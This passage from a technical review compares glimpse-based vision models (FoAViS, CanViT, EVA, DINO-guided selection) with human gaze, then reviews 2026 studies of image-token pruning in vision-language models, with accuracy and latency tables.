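Wang and colleagues also compared the squares AdaptiveNN selected with SALICON's mouse-based records of where people looked. They measured how often the recorded locations fell inside the model's squares, on a scale where random squares score 0 and squares placed by one person's gaze score 1. AdaptiveNN scored above 1, but the score does not depend on the order of fixations.

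In another test, 39 people tried to tell the model's fixations from a person's. They were right about half the time, as they would be by guessing. When the fixations were random instead of the model's, they were right at least 80% of the time. The model's fixations were therefore harder to tell from a person's than random ones, but fixations based on a simple preference for faces or the centre of the picture might also have fooled people.

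### How much the choice of place matters

Hassler and colleagues' model, FoAViS, samples each glimpse densely near the point of gaze and more sparsely further out. They trained one version with random glimpses and another that learned where to look, then tested both with several rules for choosing where to look. The saliency rule picks places where the model's own features are most active, unlike Itti and colleagues' program, which measures local contrast. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet after four glimpses.

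| How the places were chosen | Model trained on random glimpses | Model trained to choose |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 63.7% | 63.3% |
| Fixed triangle, the same for every image | 65.0% | 65.3% |
| Saliency rule | 65.6% | 66.7% |
| Learned choice | 66.3% | 68.5% |

In the first model, the saliency rule achieved most of the gain from learned choice. Placing the glimpses in a fixed triangle, regardless of the image, achieved half the gain, so much of the benefit came from spreading the glimpses out. Learned choice had a clearer advantage in the second model, which had adapted to it during training. A similar network that received the whole image, with the same total number of pixels, reached 70.5%, so selection did not improve accuracy here.

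Like people, FoAViS moved horizontally and vertically more often than diagonally. It also avoided places it had just visited, although the researchers, unlike Koch and Ullman, had not built in this behaviour. But it made longer jumps than people do. People also tend to follow a long jump to a new region with short jumps within it, and FoAViS did not.

Berreby and colleagues' model, CanViT, learned from random glimpses to reproduce the features that DINOv3 computes from the whole image. After further training it reached 84.5% on ImageNet, against 82.2% for AdaptiveNN. It also outperformed earlier glimpse models at labelling every part of a scene, even when its glimpses followed an order that worked worse than a random one. Berreby and colleagues conclude that the main weakness of earlier models on this task was how well they processed each glimpse rather than how they chose its location. But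 CanViT had a strong teacher, as DINOv3 had learned from more than 100 times as many images. Viewing order still affected CanViT's results, which were better when it moved from coarse views to fine ones than when it saw the same views in reverse.

Better recognition can also make a model's sequence of fixations less like a person's. In *EVA*, Pan, Yonekura and Kuniyoshi (2026) started from a glimpse model that classified 58% to 64% of small photographs correctly. Its similarity to human scanpaths, corrected for the tendency to look at the centre of a picture, was 0.026 to 0.057. Adding a convolutional network to process the glimpses raised accuracy to 70.0% but lowered similarity to −0.023, perhaps because a stronger network depends less on looking in the right place. Adding two mechanisms that control how widely the model explores and how much each glimpse changes its answer then raised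 accuracy to 79.8% and similarity to 0.064.

### Choosing glimpses with DINO's attention

In the test by Dallain and colleagues, DINO's attention weights selected more useful squares of an image than the saliency models GBVS and UNISAL did. The advantage over UNISAL may be partly because DINO's squares revealed more of the image. This is less likely to explain the advantage over GBVS, whose squares also revealed more than UNISAL's. When another network received only one small crop, the crop selected by GBVS worked better than a random crop but worse than one from the centre.

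The method does not save computation, because the image has to pass through DINO once to produce the map and again for classification. The map also comes from DINO's last layer, after most of the processing needed for recognition. Selecting places with maps from the first layer worked worse than selecting them at random, and performance improved sharply only with maps from after the third layer. A low-resolution first pass might reduce the computation, since maps with 8 × 8 places worked almost as well as those with 14 × 14.

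Dallain and colleagues also counted how many images the model classified correctly after at least one of ten glimpses. This count was higher than the number it classified correctly from full images, but some correct answers became wrong as the model saw more. To benefit from the higher count, a system would need a stopping rule that identifies a correct answer without the label.

### Removing image tokens in vision-language models

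Vision-language models can also benefit from dropping input, because a single image can add hundreds or thousands of tokens to the text. Many methods remove most of these image tokens without retraining the model. Image-only methods often rank tokens by the attention weights they receive in the vision encoder, before the language model has processed the question. Question-guided methods use information from the text, such as the attention weights from text tokens to image tokens.

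Papers on token removal often call a ranking of tokens based on the image alone "saliency", but their findings conflict on whether it selects salient content. *Decoupled Similarity for Task-Aware Token Pruning in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the class token's attention consistently emphasises salient content, whatever the question. *LearnPruner* (2026) reports that the same kind of attention fails to pick out visually salient regions accurately. These methods' errors are therefore evidence about selecting without a task, but not necessarily about selecting by salience.

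*When Text Matters* (Kang, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on Qwen3-VL-8B. The table shows their scores with 80% of the image tokens removed. Each test has its own scale.

| Method | Basis for keeping tokens | Text in photographs | Charts | Captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | Keeps all tokens | 83.0 | 83.5 | 63.5 |
| VisPruner | Attention within the image | 67.9 | 54.4 | 62.0 |
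| ZOO-Prune | Sensitivity to each image token | 59.1 | 59.9 | 62.7 |
| SparseVLM | Relation to the question | 70.4 | 34.0 | 63.0 |
| Kang and colleagues' method | Image first, question halfway | 80.5 | 75.2 | 63.5 |

Caption quality hardly fell, since a general description rarely depends on one small detail, but answers to questions about text got worse. One question was about the brand name on a calculator, and ZOO-Prune kept the calculator's prominent features but discarded the region with the name. Over the whole test of text in photographs, it lost 28.8% of the full model's score.

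Using the question to select parts of the image did not always help, and on charts SparseVLM did much worse than either image-only method. A question's words can match a label without indicating where the answer is. In one example, SparseVLM kept the part of a graphic with the phrase "I was the victim" but lost the number that went with it.

The layer at which tokens are removed also matters. Kang and colleagues divided images into eight regions, hid one region at a time from the language model, and measured how much this reduced the probability of the correct answer. The text's attention weights gave little indication of which regions mattered in early layers, but were much more informative in the middle layers. Their method therefore keeps extra tokens at first and makes the final choice halfway through the language model. At 80% removal, it keeps 36% of the tokens for the first half of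 the layers and 20% for the rest. The extra tokens explain only part of the improvement, because the method worked substantially better when the final choice used the question than when it used the earlier image-only ranking.

Removing more tokens lowers scores further. In *Disagree to Prune* (2026), keeping only 2.5% of the tokens reduced the score for text in photographs from 83.7 to 15.4 with VisionZip, an image-only method, and to 41.2 with FastV, which uses attention inside the language model. Even a method that uses the question can miss something small. In an example from *Representation Dynamics Reveal Semantic Saliency and Similarity for Visual Token Pruning* (2026), a model with 11.1% of its tokens left answered "none" when the correct answer was the bananas under a microwave.

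Average scores can hide such failures. In *Are We Evaluating VLM Token Pruning Right?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly and retested each one ten times with image tokens removed at random. On three common tests, more than 80% of the answers stayed correct in at least eight of the ten trials, so these tests hardly measure whether a method keeps the right tokens. On the test of text in photographs, nearly half of the answers stayed correct in three trials or fewer.

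Removing tokens also does not save a proportional amount of time. In Kang and colleagues' measurements, removing 80% of the tokens with their method reduced the time to the first word of an answer from 364 to 282 milliseconds. ZOO-Prune took 402 milliseconds, longer than the full model. The vision encoder still has to process the whole image, and choosing the tokens takes time as well.

Dropping input can therefore be a good design choice, especially when the relevant part of an image is small and the system can identify it before dropping the rest. But this efficiency is not evidence that people see the same way. AdaptiveNN may need several detailed views to recognise an object, whereas people can tell that a photograph contains an animal before they have time to move their eyes. The models' failures are not evidence against early selection in people either, because a language model that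 has lost the tokens for a calculator's brand name cannot recover them, while a person asked for the name can look at the calculator again.
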